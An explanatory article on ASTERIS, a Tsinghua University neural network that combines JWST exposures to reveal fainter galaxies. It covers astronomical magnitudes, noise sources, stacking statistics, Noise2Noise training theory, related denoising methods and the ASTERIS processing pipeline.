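# ASTERIS, Tsinghua University's AI model for revealing faint objects in telescope images

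## Faint objects, noise and stacked exposures

ASTERIS is a neural network that combines several telescope images of the same patch of sky into a single image with less noise than plain averaging leaves. A team at Tsinghua University in Beijing built it to reveal stars and galaxies too faint to see in the averaged images. They tested it mostly on data from the James Webb Space Telescope (JWST), the infrared observatory that NASA operates with the European and Canadian space agencies. Its Chinese name is 星衍.

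*Science* published the research article, Guo (2026), online on 19 February 2026, nine months after the team submitted it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Deeper detection limits in astronomical imaging using self-supervised spatiotemporal denoising*, give nearly the same text together with the supplement, which contains most of the technical detail. Chinese accounts often date the article to 20 February because of the time difference. BNRist, a Tsinghua research centre to which several of the authors belong, gives 20 February as the Beijing date in its newsletter, *北京信息科学与技术国家研究中心简报* (2026).

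The paper has thirteen authors from engineering and astronomy. Yuduo Guo and Hao Zhang, postdoctoral researchers in the Department of Automation, share first authorship with Mingyu Li, a doctoral student in astronomy. The corresponding authors are Qionghai Dai and Jiamin Wu of Automation and Zheng Cai of Astronomy. The work was split roughly by field: the engineers developed the method, and the astronomers prepared the telescope data and studied the galaxies. Dai's laboratory works on imaging technology in general, and eight days before this paper it published a method for 3D printing with holographic light.

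The name ASTERIS has two official expansions. In the article it stands for Astronomical Self-supervised Transformer-based Denoising, with some letters taken from inside the words. In the press release, *Tsinghua University's AI-Powered "ASTERIS" Model Pushes the Frontiers of Deep-Universe Exploration* (2026), it stands for Astronomical Spatiotemporal Enhancement and Reconstruction for Image Synthesis. The first describes the method better. A transformer is a type of neural network that weighs how different parts of its input relate to one another, and "self-supervised" here means that the network learned from noisy images alone, using a variant of a technique called Noise2Noise. "Image synthesis" usually means generating pictures, and a sceptical astronomer would first want to know whether the network generates anything that was not in the sky.

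Most of the coverage repeated the press release. *Chinese scientists develop AI model to push deep-space exploration*, a Xinhua report in The Star, credited the model with the deepest deep-space images ever produced and with more than 160 candidate galaxies from the early universe. CGTN (2026) compared the gain to widening JWST's mirror from about 6 metres to nearly 10. Sky & Telescope's *AI Reveals New Galaxies in James Webb Space Telescope Images* (2026) simply reported features "a full magnitude fainter than before". All the headlines stem from that one-magnitude gain, and its significance depends on how astronomers measure faintness and why observing for longer is such a slow way to reveal fainter objects.

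### Measuring faintness

Astronomers give brightness on a logarithmic scale of magnitudes that runs backwards, so that higher numbers are fainter. On the AB system, the version that Guo and colleagues use, a source has magnitude

$$m = -2.5\,\log_{10}(f/\text{nJy}) + 31.4$$

where $f$ is its flux density, the power that arrives per square metre of collecting area and per hertz of frequency. The unit is the nanojansky (nJy), or $10^{-35}$ watts per square metre per hertz. A source of exactly 1 nJy has magnitude 31.4. Turned round, the formula reads $f = 10^{0.4(31.4-m)}$, which makes a source of magnitude 31 worth 1.45 nJy and one of magnitude 32 worth 0.58 nJy. The ratio is $10^{0.4} \approx 2.512$, and it is the same for any two sources one magnitude apart.

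JWST's mirror has a collecting area of about 25 square metres. Through the F115W filter, which is about 0.2 μm wide and centred at 1.15 μm, the telescope receives roughly one photon every nine seconds from a source of magnitude 31, and one about every 23 seconds from a source of magnitude 32. These rates don't include losses in the optics.

An exposure is one image taken in a single session. In GLIMPSE, a JWST programme that observed one galaxy-cluster field extremely deeply, each exposure through the F115W filter lasted 837.5 seconds, just under 14 minutes. In that time, the mirror collects about 90 photons from the magnitude-31 source and 36 from the fainter one. GLIMPSE took 168 such exposures, 39.1 hours in all, which is why its data appear throughout the tests of ASTERIS.

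Diffraction and small imperfections in the optics spread the light from a point source into a blur called the point spread function (PSF). In the F115W filter of NIRCam, JWST's near-infrared camera, the PSF has a sharp core surrounded by faint, wide wings. The core is about 0.036 arcseconds wide at half its peak brightness, slightly less than one 0.04-arcsecond pixel in the processed images. A circle must have a radius of about 0.14 arcseconds, covering 38 pixels, to contain 80% of the light. Software measures a source by adding up the light inside such a circle, called an aperture, so the measurement includes the noise from all 38 pixels.

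The signal-to-noise ratio (S/N) is the measured light of a source divided by the uncertainty that noise puts on it. In their galaxy search, Guo and colleagues measured this uncertainty directly by placing 10,000 apertures of 0.1-arcsecond radius at random on empty sky and taking the scatter of the total light in each. A simpler method is to measure the scatter σ (the standard deviation) of single background pixels and multiply it by $\sqrt{n}$ for an aperture of $n$ pixels. This understates the noise because it assumes that the pixels vary independently, and they are not fully independent, for reasons explained below.

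The 5σ depth of an image is the magnitude at which a source is five times as bright as the noise measured in the same aperture. A source of magnitude 31 has a flux of 1.45 nJy, so an image with a 5σ depth of 31 has 0.29 nJy of noise in the aperture. A depth of 32 requires the noise to be 0.12 nJy.

The threshold is set at 5σ because an image has many places where noise could be mistaken for a galaxy. The JADES Origins Field, the deep JWST field where the team later searched for distant galaxies, covers 9.08 square arcminutes, enough for about a million side-by-side apertures of 0.1-arcsecond radius. If the noise followed a bell curve, about 1,400 of those apertures would be expected to exceed 3σ by chance, but only 0.3 would be expected to exceed 5σ. Real noise has more extreme values than a bell curve, so the true numbers are higher.

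Astronomers use redshift, written $z$, as a measure of a galaxy's distance. The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels, multiplying its wavelength by $1+z$. Light with a higher redshift has travelled for longer and left its source at an earlier time. Ultraviolet light that left a hydrogen atom at 0.12 μm at $z = 9$, about 540 million years after the Big Bang in the cosmological model that the team adopted, reaches a telescope at 1.2 μm, which is in the infrared. Observing galaxies this distant therefore requires an infrared telescope, and because they are also small, the telescope must be able to detect very faint light.

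### Where the noise comes from

Some noise comes from the light itself. Photons arrive at random, so the number a pixel collects varies between exposures, typically by about $\sqrt{N}$ around an average of $N$. Unwanted photons add this noise too, and for faint sources they make up nearly all the light. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pixel receives an average of 100 photons from the sky and 2 from a galaxy in each exposure. Subtracting the sky's average level is easy, but this leaves its random variation of about 10 photons, which hides the 2 from the galaxy.

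The sky is bright for several reasons. The zodiacal light comes from dust between the planets, which scatters sunlight and glows faintly with its own warmth. The Milky Way adds a diffuse glow. The Chinese newspaper reporter 邓, in *最暗弱深空星系图绘制成功*, also lists the combined light of distant galaxies too faint to separate. The telescope itself is warm enough to emit infrared light. On the ground, the atmosphere scatters and emits far more light than any of these sources, which is one reason for putting a telescope in space.

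The detector also adds noise. Each readout of a pixel's charge introduces a small random error. The electronics also drift slowly during the readout, which produces 1/f noise, or flicker noise, strongest at low frequencies. Because the electronics read the pixels one after another along each row, a slow drift shows up in the image as horizontal stripes. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, leave bright spots and streaks where they hit the detector.

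Guo and colleagues name most of these noise sources without ranking them, but some matter more than others. NIRCam observes between about 0.6 and 5 μm, where zodiacal light normally makes up most of the background. JWST's own heat becomes the main problem only in the mid-infrared, beyond about 12 μm, which a different instrument covers. The telescope's thermal radiation, which Tsinghua University and several news reports list among the chief obstacles, is therefore a minor one for these images. Readout noise matters more in narrow filters and short exposures, which collect few sky photons. In long exposures through wide filters, fluctuations in the sky background dominate, and a better detector would not remove them because they come from real photons.

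### Stacking

The standard remedy is to take many exposures and average them, which astronomers call co-addition or stacking. The telescope shifts its pointing slightly between exposures, a practice called dithering, so that a galaxy falls on a different part of the detector each time. A dead pixel then spoils only one exposure of the galaxy. Uneven patches in the detector's response, or in the background it records, also land on a different part of the sky each time and partly average out.

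To stack exposures, software first aligns them by matching the sources in each one to a catalogue of known positions, then resamples them all onto the common grid of 0.04-arcsecond pixels. Each point on the sky now has one value per exposure. The software throws out values far outside the normal scatter and averages the rest. If seven exposures give values between 8 and 12 and the eighth gives 400, a cosmic ray almost certainly hit the eighth. Keeping that value would raise the average from around 10 to almost 60.

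How much does this help? Write each exposure's value as $x_i = s + n_i$, with $s$ the true signal and $n_i$ noise that averages zero and has variance $\sigma^2$. The average of $M$ exposures contains $s$ unchanged. If the noise terms are independent, their variances add, and

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{1}{M^2}\left(\sigma^2 + \dots + \sigma^2\right) = \frac{M\sigma^2}{M^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}$$

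The noise in the average is therefore $\sigma/\sqrt{M}$, and the S/N grows by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$. In the invented example above, the galaxy had an S/N of 0.2 in one exposure. Averaging 100 exposures raises it to 2, and reaching 5 takes 625.

Stacking $M$ exposures deepens an image by $2.5\log_{10}\sqrt{M}$, or $1.25\log_{10}M$, magnitudes. Going one magnitude deeper means detecting a source 2.512 times fainter, so the noise has to fall by a factor of 2.512 and the exposure time has to grow by a factor of $2.512^2 \approx 6.3$. Guo and colleagues, citing JWST's exposure-time calculator, write that reaching a 5σ depth of 31 magnitudes in F115W takes 4 days of exposure and reaching 32 takes approximately a month. The simple rule gives a similar figure of 25 days for 32 magnitudes. By the same rule, a depth of 33 would take more than five months on a single field through a single filter,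 on a telescope that astronomers all over the world compete to use.

A program that really gained one magnitude from existing exposures would be worth more than five times the observing time already spent on them. The size of that gain is both the appeal of ASTERIS and a reason to examine the claim carefully.

### What one magnitude is and is not

CGTN's comparison with a bigger mirror is more accurate than most such comparisons, but it applies only to depth, not sharpness. A mirror 1.58 times as wide, 9.5 metres instead of 6, has 2.5 times the area. It collects 2.5 times as much light from both the galaxy and the sky, which improves the S/N by only $\sqrt{2.5}$, or about 1.6. The wider mirror also has a narrower PSF, so the galaxy's light is mixed with light from a smaller patch of sky. This improves the S/N by another factor of 1.6, bringing the total gain to 2.5, at least for a point source.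 At most, ASTERIS can match that gain in depth. It doesn't narrow the PSF, so two galaxies that blur together in JWST's images still blur together, whereas a 10-metre telescope might separate them.

Wavelength range is a separate property from both depth and resolution. The Star and CGTN both wrongly report that the model extended JWST's range from visible light at 500 nanometres to the mid-infrared at 5 μm. The filters and detectors fix which wavelengths an image records, so processing finished images cannot extend the range. Guo and colleagues trained and tested the model on images taken through filters centred between 0.70 and 4.80 μm, all of which were part of NIRCam from the start. Most likely, somebody turned a statement about the range over which the model works into a claim that the model had widened it.

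### Noise that pixels share

The derivation of the √M rule assumed that every noise term was independent of the others. Suppose instead that the noise in any two exposures has a correlation ρ. The variance of the average then becomes

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{x}) = \frac{\sigma^2}{M}\left[1 + (M-1)\rho\right]$$

and however large $M$ grows, it never drops below $\rho\sigma^2$. Even a small ρ does damage. With 168 exposures and independent noise, the average has 0.077 times the noise of one exposure. With a correlation of only 1% the figure is 0.126, and another thousand exposures could not bring it below 0.1.

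Real exposures do share noise. Scattered light can fall on the detector in a similar pattern from one exposure to the next. Errors in the correction for uneven pixels stay fixed to the detector, and dithering shifts their position on the sky without removing them. When the team prepared the JADES Origins Field data, they inspected the exposures by eye and discarded 27 that had strong scattered light or periodic wave-like artefacts. Weaker versions of these patterns presumably remain in the exposures they kept.

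Neighbouring pixels within one image also share noise. The stripes from 1/f noise shift whole stretches of a row up or down together, and data processing subtracts them imperfectly, amplifier by amplifier. Resampling adds more shared noise because the grid of an exposure never lines up exactly with the common grid, so each new pixel combines values from several old ones. Two neighbours that use the same old pixel share its error. The PSF, which Guo and colleagues also name as a cause, ties pixels together only where the sky has structure, such as the faint outskirts of a galaxy or a scatter of sources too dim to pick out. Photons from a smooth sky land independently of one another whatever the optics do.

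Shared noise is bad for stacking, but the pixels it affects can help estimate it. If a stripe raises a hundred pixels at once, ninety-nine of them carry information about the error in the hundredth. Guo and colleagues argue that because some of the noise is correlated between pixels and exposures, an algorithm could in principle learn its patterns and remove them. Zodiacal photons arrive at random, so one pixel's excess can't be used to predict its neighbour's. This randomness causes most of the noise in NIRCam's wide filters, and the only way to reduce it is to pool pixels that belong to the same source.

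Smoothing is the crudest form of pooling. It replaces every pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, so independent fluctuations partly cancel. One method the team compared with ASTERIS used a Gaussian kernel with a standard deviation of one pixel. On independent noise, that kernel cuts the scatter between pixels by a factor of 3.5, more than the factor of about 2.5 that corresponds to one magnitude. But it also blurs the galaxies. A point source with a core 0.036 arcseconds wide comes out about 0.1 arcseconds wide, and two sources 0.08 arcseconds apart merge into one. The source's peak also drops as its light spreads, so detection improves much less than the fall in noise suggests, and an image can look far cleaner while revealing hardly anything new.

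A smoothing kernel applies the same weights everywhere, whether to a galaxy or to empty sky. It would be better to vary the weights with the content of the image, averaging over a wide area in blank background, a narrow one across a compact source, and an elongated one along a spiral arm. Choosing these weights requires knowing what noise and galaxies look like in a particular camera, and a neural network has to learn this from images in which the two are already mixed.

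## Learning to remove noise from noisy images alone

A denoising network takes in a noisy image and outputs another image of the same size. It has up to millions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them slightly after each example to reduce some measure of error. In supervised denoising, each example is a pair of images of the same scene, one noisy and one clean. The network receives the noisy image, and software compares its output with the clean one, called the target.

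Photographers can make pairs of noisy and clean images by taking a short exposure and then a long one on a tripod. Astronomers can do the same, but at the depths they care about, the long exposure is still noisy. Even the average of all 168 GLIMPSE exposures has about 8% of the noise of a single one, and few fields have comparable data. *AstroSURE* (Vaheb, Fabbro and Draper, 2026), which compares denoising methods on simulated and real telescope images, adds that stacking exposures can introduce artefacts into the target image, and that networks trained on stacks often work poorly on images from other instruments.

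The other option is to simulate the sky, which gives a perfectly clean target. But the programmer then has to decide what errors the detector introduces and how many faint galaxies there are, and astronomers searching for early galaxies are trying to measure that number. Guo and colleagues also argue that real noise is too complicated and variable for simulated images to match.

### Training against a second noisy image

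In 2018, Lehtinen, Munkberg and colleagues at Nvidia, Aalto University and MIT showed in *Noise2Noise* that the training target doesn't need to be clean. They start with a set of unreliable thermometer readings $y$ and look for the single number $z$ closest to them. If "closest" means the smallest average squared difference, $z$ is the mean, because that is where the derivative $2(z-\mathbb{E}[y])$ is zero. If it means the smallest average absolute difference, $z$ is the median, because the derivative is then the share of readings below $z$ minus the share above it.

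A network solves this problem separately for every input. Many different scenes could have produced the same noisy image $x$, so squared error pushes the output towards the average of all the possible targets for $x$, the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]$. Absolute error pushes it towards the conditional median. When the input doesn't determine the exact position of an edge, averaging blends the possible positions and the edge looks blurred.

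It also has a benefit. Take two exposures of one scene, $x=s+n$ and $y=s+n'$, where $s$ is the true signal. Feed $x$ to the network and use $y$ as the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-s)^2\big]-2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-s)\,n'\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[n'^2\big]$$

If $n'$ averages zero whatever the values of $s$ and $n$, the middle term vanishes. The last term is the variance of the target's noise, $\sigma^2$, and nothing the network does can change it. What remains is

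$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-s)^2\big]+\sigma^2$$

The error against the noisy target is the error against the true signal plus a constant, $\sigma^2$, so the same parameters minimise both. The network can't predict random noise that isn't in its input, so its measured error never falls below $\sigma^2$, and it minimises that error by outputting the signal.

Training on noisy targets works nearly as well in practice as in theory. Lehtinen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to photographs and scored the results in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. Training on clean targets gave 31.63 and training on noisy ones 31.61, a difference of about half a percent in squared error. BM3D, a widely used conventional method that filters similar patches of an image together, scored 30.89.

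With a limited number of exposures, noisy targets can even be better than clean ones. The same group limited training to 2,000 noisy images. The network did worst when these covered 100 scenes, each with one noisy image as input and the average of the other 19 as a "clean" target. Pairing the individual noisy images of each scene in every possible way improved the result by several tenths of a decibel, and using two noisy images of each of 1,000 scenes improved it by several tenths more. *Noise2Noise* also suits astronomy because deep surveys already take many exposures of each field. In biomedicine, the burden of acquiring a second, perfectly aligned image is a main limit on the method, according to *Lightweight Data-Free Denoising for Detail-Preserving Biomedical Image Restoration* (2025).

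### Noise that the network keeps

The derivation rests on three premises: the two exposures have independent noise, the target's noise averages zero, and both show the same scene.

Photon noise and readout noise meet the first premise because they differ in every exposure. It doesn't matter much if neighbouring pixels within one exposure share noise, as they do after resampling. When Lehtinen and colleagues blurred the added noise to correlate it across pixels, training slowed but the final quality stayed within 0.1 decibels.

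If the input and the target contain the same noise pattern $c$, $s+c$ replaces $s$ throughout the derivation, and the network learns to reproduce $s+c$. How much of $c$ survives depends on how well the network can detect it. If Gaussian noise in a single blank pixel has a correlation of 1% between exposures, the best prediction of the target is 1% of the input's value, so hardly any noise survives. But a patch of scattered light covers hundreds of pixels, so the network can average over them to detect the patch and reproduce nearly all of it.

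Dithering moves a badly calibrated pixel to a different part of the sky in each exposure, so the target has no error where the input has one, and the network learns to remove the error. The input and target must come from different pointings, because two exposures taken at the same pointing share every fixed defect.

Dithering does not help the network remove structure that is fixed on the sky. Diffuse light from the Milky Way and the glow around a bright star appear in the same place in every aligned exposure. So do the star's diffraction spikes, as long as the telescope keeps its orientation. The network will therefore preserve all of these as faithfully as it preserves a galaxy.

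The assumption that noise averages to zero fails if software cuts off high values. Measurements of a source of flux 2 with noise of σ = 1 average 2, but if the software discards every value above 3, the rest average only 1.7. Lehtinen and colleagues mention the same problem with overexposed photographs. ASTERIS trains only on values below 3σ, so in principle it has a small bias of this kind, though the bias matters less for fainter sources.

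The third premise, that both exposures show the same scene, holds for most of the sky, apart from asteroids and variable stars. Huang, Li and colleagues (2021) showed in *Neighbor2Neighbor* that when the two scenes differ by an amount ε, an extra term proportional to ε pulls the network away from the true signal. In telescope images, the most likely cause of such a difference is imperfect alignment. If stars in the target are sometimes slightly to the left of those in the input and sometimes slightly to the right, the conditional mean is a wider star.

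### A one-pixel example

Even a perfectly trained network can make an image look much better without making it any easier to find sources. Suppose that each pixel stands alone. The noise has σ = 1, 1% of pixels contain a source of flux 2, and the rest are blank. The chance that a pixel with observed value $x$ contains a source is

$$P(\text{source}\mid x)=\frac{0.01\,e^{-(x-2)^2/2}}{0.01\,e^{-(x-2)^2/2}+0.99\,e^{-x^2/2}}=\frac{1}{1+99\,e^{\,2-2x}}$$

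and the conditional mean, which is the output of the best possible network, is twice this chance.

| Observed value | Chance of a source | Network's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14% | 0.003 |
| 2 | 6.9% | 0.14 |
| 3 | 36% | 0.71 |
| 4 | 80% | 1.6 |

Because sources are rare, the network treats most bright pixels as noise and dims them. The average output for blank pixels is 0.017 with a scatter of 0.059, so the background is 17 times smoother than before. The average output for pixels with a source is 0.33, which exceeds the background average by 5.3 times the scatter. The apparent S/N has therefore risen from 2 to more than 5.

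But the output rises steadily with the observed value, so denoising leaves the pixels in the same order of brightness. In a million pixels, a cut at an observed value of 3 selects about 1,590 of the 10,000 sources and 1,340 blank pixels. A cut at 0.71 in the denoised image selects exactly the same pixels. Every other cut on the denoised image also matches one on the original, so none separates sources from blank pixels any better.

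The denoised image makes it easier to choose a bad threshold. An astronomer who sets a 5σ threshold using the smaller scatter will accept every pixel above 0.31. That corresponds to an observed value of only 2.45, and it lets in about 7,100 blank pixels along with 3,300 sources. Nearly all the denoised background values are close to zero, but a few form a long tail. If they followed a bell curve, fewer than one blank pixel in a million would pass. A 5σ depth measured on any denoised image therefore needs care.

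The network in this example can also invent sources. When a noise peak reaches 4, it outputs 1.6, a fairly convincing source where there is none. It has calculated the odds correctly, but one in five pixels with this value contains only noise. The calculation depends on the network's prior, which is what it has learned about typical images, in this case that 1% of pixels contain a source of flux 2. If the prior were wrong, the outputs would be wrong too. The network also makes sources fainter. A true flux of 2 comes out as 0.33 on average, so anyone measuring brightness on a denoised image has to check for this.

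Minimizing absolute error instead of squared error with clean targets would give exactly 0 for observed values below 3.3 and exactly 2 above, erasing 90% of the sources. With noisy targets, it would give about 0.09 for an observed value of 2 and 1.7 for 4. These results differ because the median of a noisy target generally isn't the median of the true signal. The guarantee that noisy targets are as good as clean ones therefore holds for squared error but not for absolute error, and ASTERIS uses a mixture of the two.

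### Where a real gain can come from

To improve detection, a network has to change how pixels rank against one another, which requires information from outside each pixel. If four pixels each record a flux from the same source at twice the noise level, and their noise is independent, their sum has an S/N of 4. With a detection threshold that 0.13% of blank positions pass, using the sum instead of a single pixel raises the share of such sources found from 16% to 84%.

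Aperture measurements already add up neighbouring pixels, but they weight them equally. Suppose that half of a star's light falls on one pixel and an eighth on each of the four around it. Adding the five gives an S/N of $F/(\sigma\sqrt5)=0.45\,F/\sigma$, where $F$ is the total flux. Weighting each pixel by its expected share of the light, $p_i$, raises the S/N to $(F/\sigma)\sqrt{\sum p_i^2}=0.56\,F/\sigma$, a 25% improvement, equivalent to 0.24 magnitudes. A program can do this without any learning if it is given the PSF. A network can learn suitable weights for galaxies of many shapes and also learn that a lone bright pixel with dark neighbours is unlikely to be a star.

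A network can also gain by removing noise that pixels share. Suppose a stripe shifts the values of 100 pixels by the same random amount, with a scatter of 1, and each pixel also has independent noise of 1. The total noise in each pixel is then 1.41. Averaging 99 of the pixels gives the shift to within 0.1, and subtracting that average from the remaining pixel reduces its noise to 1.005, a gain of 0.37 magnitudes. Standard processing of JWST images already removes most of the striping, so in practice a network can gain only from what remains.

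Separate exposures are a subtler case. Everyone knows that more exposures help, but the question for ASTERIS is whether a network can get more out of eight exposures than out of their average. For independent Gaussian noise of equal strength, it can't. The probability of the observed values $x_1,\dots,x_M$, given a true signal $s$, is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)=\exp\left(-\frac{M(\bar x-s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\times\exp\left(-\sum_i\frac{(x_i-\bar x)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

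and the second factor doesn't contain $s$. Everything the exposures reveal about the signal is in their average $\bar x$. Keeping them apart can help only where real noise breaks these assumptions: when a cosmic ray has hit one exposure too weakly for the outlier rejection to catch it, when some exposures are noisier than others, or when a pattern runs through one exposure and is missing from the rest. It can also help if dithering has made the exposures sample a compact source at slightly different points.

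A fair test therefore compares how many sources each method finds at the same share of false detections. Vaheb and colleagues did this with simulated images, using networks that each work on one exposure at a time. With no more than 1% of detections false, they found fewer than 40% of the objects in the raw images. Networks trained with *Noise2Noise* and absolute error raised this to between 61% and 63%, and the best network trained with clean targets reached 65%. The networks made real objects easier to rank above noise, and because each used only one exposure, this improvement must come from neighbouring pixels. The gains were smaller on real images. In data from the Hubble Space Telescope, the share of catalogued objects found rose from 31.1% to 35.7%, while the share of detections missing from the catalogue fell slightly, from 66.8% to 65.5%. Images from the ground-based Canada-France-Hawaii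 Telescope showed almost no gain, which the researchers attributed to the network having started from simulations of a space telescope.

### Single images and microscopes

Soon after *Noise2Noise*, other groups tried to train networks without the second exposure. *Noise2Void* (Krull, Buchholz and Jug, 2018) hides a pixel from the network and trains the network to predict its value from the surrounding pixels. If noise is independent from pixel to pixel, the surrounding pixels contain no information about the hidden pixel's noise, so the network can predict only its signal. The paper reports two failures that matter for astronomy. The network removed a bright, isolated pixel because it couldn't be predicted from its surroundings, and in a microscope image it removed the random noise but left a striped pattern from the camera more visible than before. The first failure is a serious concern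 for JWST's F115W images, where the core of a star is narrower than one pixel. In the simulations by Vaheb and colleagues, a closely related method, Noise2Self, suppressed sources along with the noise and produced about seven times the squared error of the untouched images.

*Neighbor2Neighbor* makes both images from one exposure. It divides the exposure into blocks of two by two pixels and randomly picks two adjacent pixels from each block, one for the input and one for the target. This gives two half-size images of nearly the same scene. Neighbouring pixels differ slightly in true brightness, so ε isn't zero. Huang and colleagues found that ignoring this smooths the image too much, so they added a correction to the training. The method also requires the noise in neighbouring pixels to be independent, but in resampled JWST images it isn't.

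A third approach replaces the target with a formula from 1981, Stein's unbiased risk estimator (SURE). For an image $y$ of $m$ pixels with Gaussian noise of known σ, it estimates the squared error as

$$\|y-f(y)\|^2-m\sigma^2+2\sigma^2\sum_k\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial y_k}$$

The last term measures how strongly each output pixel follows its own input. For a network that copies its input, the first term is zero and the sum is $m$, so the estimate is $m\sigma^2$, the error of an untouched image. Vaheb and colleagues use this method when they have only single exposures. They found it almost as good as *Noise2Noise*, but it requires a good model of the noise.

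The laboratory behind ASTERIS first worked on this problem in microscopy. Biologists must film living cells in dim light to avoid harming them, so, like astronomers, they have few photons to work with. The laboratory's DeepCAD model learns from successive frames of a film, used as input and target, so it needs no clean recording. *Real-time denoising enables high-sensitivity fluorescence time-lapse imaging* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) cut the model from 16.3 million parameters to 1.0 million, which made it fast enough to run while the microscope was recording. Pairing frames fails when the cells change too quickly between them. *Spatial redundancy transformer for self-supervised fluorescence image denoising* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced SRDTrans, which takes its pairs from adjacent pixels instead. It also replaces DeepCAD's convolutional network, which combines nearby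 pixels, with a transformer that can relate distant pixels and frames.

One of their tests closely resembles a search for faint stars. They simulated images of single glowing molecules, which appear as points of light in noise, and compared detections with the known positions. Their score, the number of correct detections divided by the total number of real molecules and false detections, rose from 14% to 86% after denoising. They trained a separate network for each noise level, using the same images that it then cleaned. Xinyang Li, the first author of both papers, is also one of ASTERIS's thirteen authors. A later paper from the same laboratory, *Leveraging spatial-angular redundancy for self-supervised denoising of 3D fluorescence imaging* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), uses the overlap between views from different angles to remove noise.

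### Earlier attempts in astronomy

In *Noise2Astro* (2022), Zhang, Nord and colleagues tested *Noise2Noise* on simulated galaxies. The network recovered about 98% of the light from large, smooth galaxies when the noise came from photon counting and 96% when it was Gaussian. It did worse where brightness peaked sharply, and the team masked out each galaxy's centre before fitting its shape. They concluded that the method could suit faint, diffuse objects. Early galaxies are faint but compact, so this result provides little evidence about them, and the study didn't test detection.

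Liu and colleagues published a method called DenoisingTDR in *Nature Astronomy* in 2025. *Astronomical Image Denoising by Self-Supervised Deep Learning and Restoration Processes*, a post about the work on a Springer Nature website, describes three steps: train a network on one randomly chosen image, use it to denoise similar images, then limit the change in each pixel to the noise level. According to the post, this cut the noise in solar images to about a quarter and made 10-second Hubble exposures look more like 100-second ones. With plain stacking, ten times the exposure reaches sources 1.25 magnitudes fainter, but a resemblance between images doesn't establish how many more sources an astronomer could find. The limit on pixel changes protects bright objects well, but the network could completely erase a source fainter than the noise without exceeding that limit. Vaheb and colleagues similarly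 complain that correcting pixels by arbitrary thresholds risks discarding faint sources.

Guo and colleagues criticise much of the earlier work for judging success by the S/N of the whole image. The one-pixel example shows that this can improve while detection stays the same. They judge ASTERIS mainly by completeness, the share of true sources it finds, and purity, the share of its detections that are real. The *Noise2Noise* network they built for comparison cleans a finished stack, while ASTERIS takes in eight aligned, unaveraged exposures and trains against eight others of the same field. The software redraws both sets before every pass through the data, so the network trains on the same patch of sky under many combinations of noise. Vaheb and colleagues count the need for so many exposures and the size of the network as drawbacks. Whether the extra data are worthwhile depends on how far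 JWST's noise departs from independent, equal, Gaussian noise, for which averaging would have been enough.

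## How ASTERIS works

ASTERIS replaces the averaging step in the usual processing of telescope images. Standard software first turns the raw detector readings into calibrated exposures, a stage called data reduction. Normally, an astronomer would then average the exposures and run a source-detection program on the result. ASTERIS instead uses a neural network to combine the exposures, eight at a time. Its output has the same pixel grid and brightness units as an averaged image, so the detection program can run on it and no later step has to change.

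### From raw data to a data cube

Guo and colleagues reduced the images with version 1.15.1 of the standard JWST pipeline. NIRCam reads each pixel several times during an exposure while charge builds up, and the rate of build-up gives the brightness. A cosmic ray adds charge all at once, so the pipeline detects cosmic rays as sudden jumps between readings. The team set the jump threshold at 3σ and left that stage's other settings at their defaults. They added steps to subtract the stripes from 1/f noise and to reduce scattered light in the short-wavelength detectors. To align the exposures, they used a catalogue from the JADES survey for the JADES Origins Field (JOF) and one from the ground-based DESI Legacy Imaging Surveys for everything else.

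Alignment matters because the core of a star in the F115W filter is narrower than one pixel. ASTERIS has no built-in step for correcting small shifts between exposures. Guan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deep Learning-Based Method for Enhancing the Signal-to-Noise Ratio*, count this among its main weaknesses. They adapted ASTERIS to star sensors, the cameras spacecraft use to work out their orientation. Vibration moves the stars slightly between these cameras' images.

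The aligned exposures form a data cube. Two of its axes give the position on the sky and the third gives the exposure number, so eight exposures of 1650 × 1650 pixels make a cube of about 22 million values. The paper calls the third axis "temporal", but the order of the exposures has no meaning because the sky hardly changes between them.

### Splitting the cube at 3σ

The brightest pixels in a deep image can exceed the background noise thousands of times over, and ASTERIS leaves them out of the denoising. The software measures σ from the pixel values across all the aligned exposures, then divides the cube at 3σ. Values below the threshold form the faint part, which goes to the network. Values above it form the bright part, which the software combines by taking the median across exposures and puts back at the end. Three invented pixels, with values in units of σ above the background, show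 what happens:

| Pixel | Values in the eight exposures | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Faint galaxy | 0.9, −0.6, 1.4, 0.2, 0.7, −0.3, 1.1, 0.6 | All eight values go to the network |
| Empty sky with a cosmic ray | 0.3, −1.1, 0.8, −0.2, 40, 0.5, −0.7, 0.1 | The 40 goes to the bright part, where the median removes it |
| Star | 49, 51, 50, 52, 48, 50, 51, 49 | All eight values go to the bright part, and their median is 50 |

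The galaxy pixel averages 0.5, which gives it an S/N of only 1.4 in an ordinary stack. The star pixel doesn't need denoising. If the noise is Gaussian, its median is about 16% noisier than its average would be, but the pixel is so bright that its S/N is still high. As a side benefit, the network can't alter the bright parts of stars and galaxies, because it never processes them.

The threshold applies to single exposures, and averaging them raises the S/N. A pixel at 3σ in each of eight exposures has an S/N of $3\sqrt8 \approx 8.5$ in their average. The faint part therefore includes many pixels that an ordinary stack would already show clearly. When the team added artificial stars to JWST images, only those of about magnitude 30 or brighter had pixels above the threshold.

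Pixels near the threshold are harder to handle. A pixel whose true brightness is exactly 3σ exceeds the threshold in about half of its exposures, so its light ends up in both parts. If the network's output and the median stack were joined badly, a visible step could appear around every bright galaxy. To check, Guo and colleagues plotted the brightness along lines through an image from Medium Bands, Mega Science, a JWST survey they had kept out of the training data. They found no step at the boundary.

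ASTERIS trains only on the faint part, as the *Science* article by Guo states. In the version by Guo and colleagues, the methods summary mistakenly refers to the bright part, but the supplement is correct.

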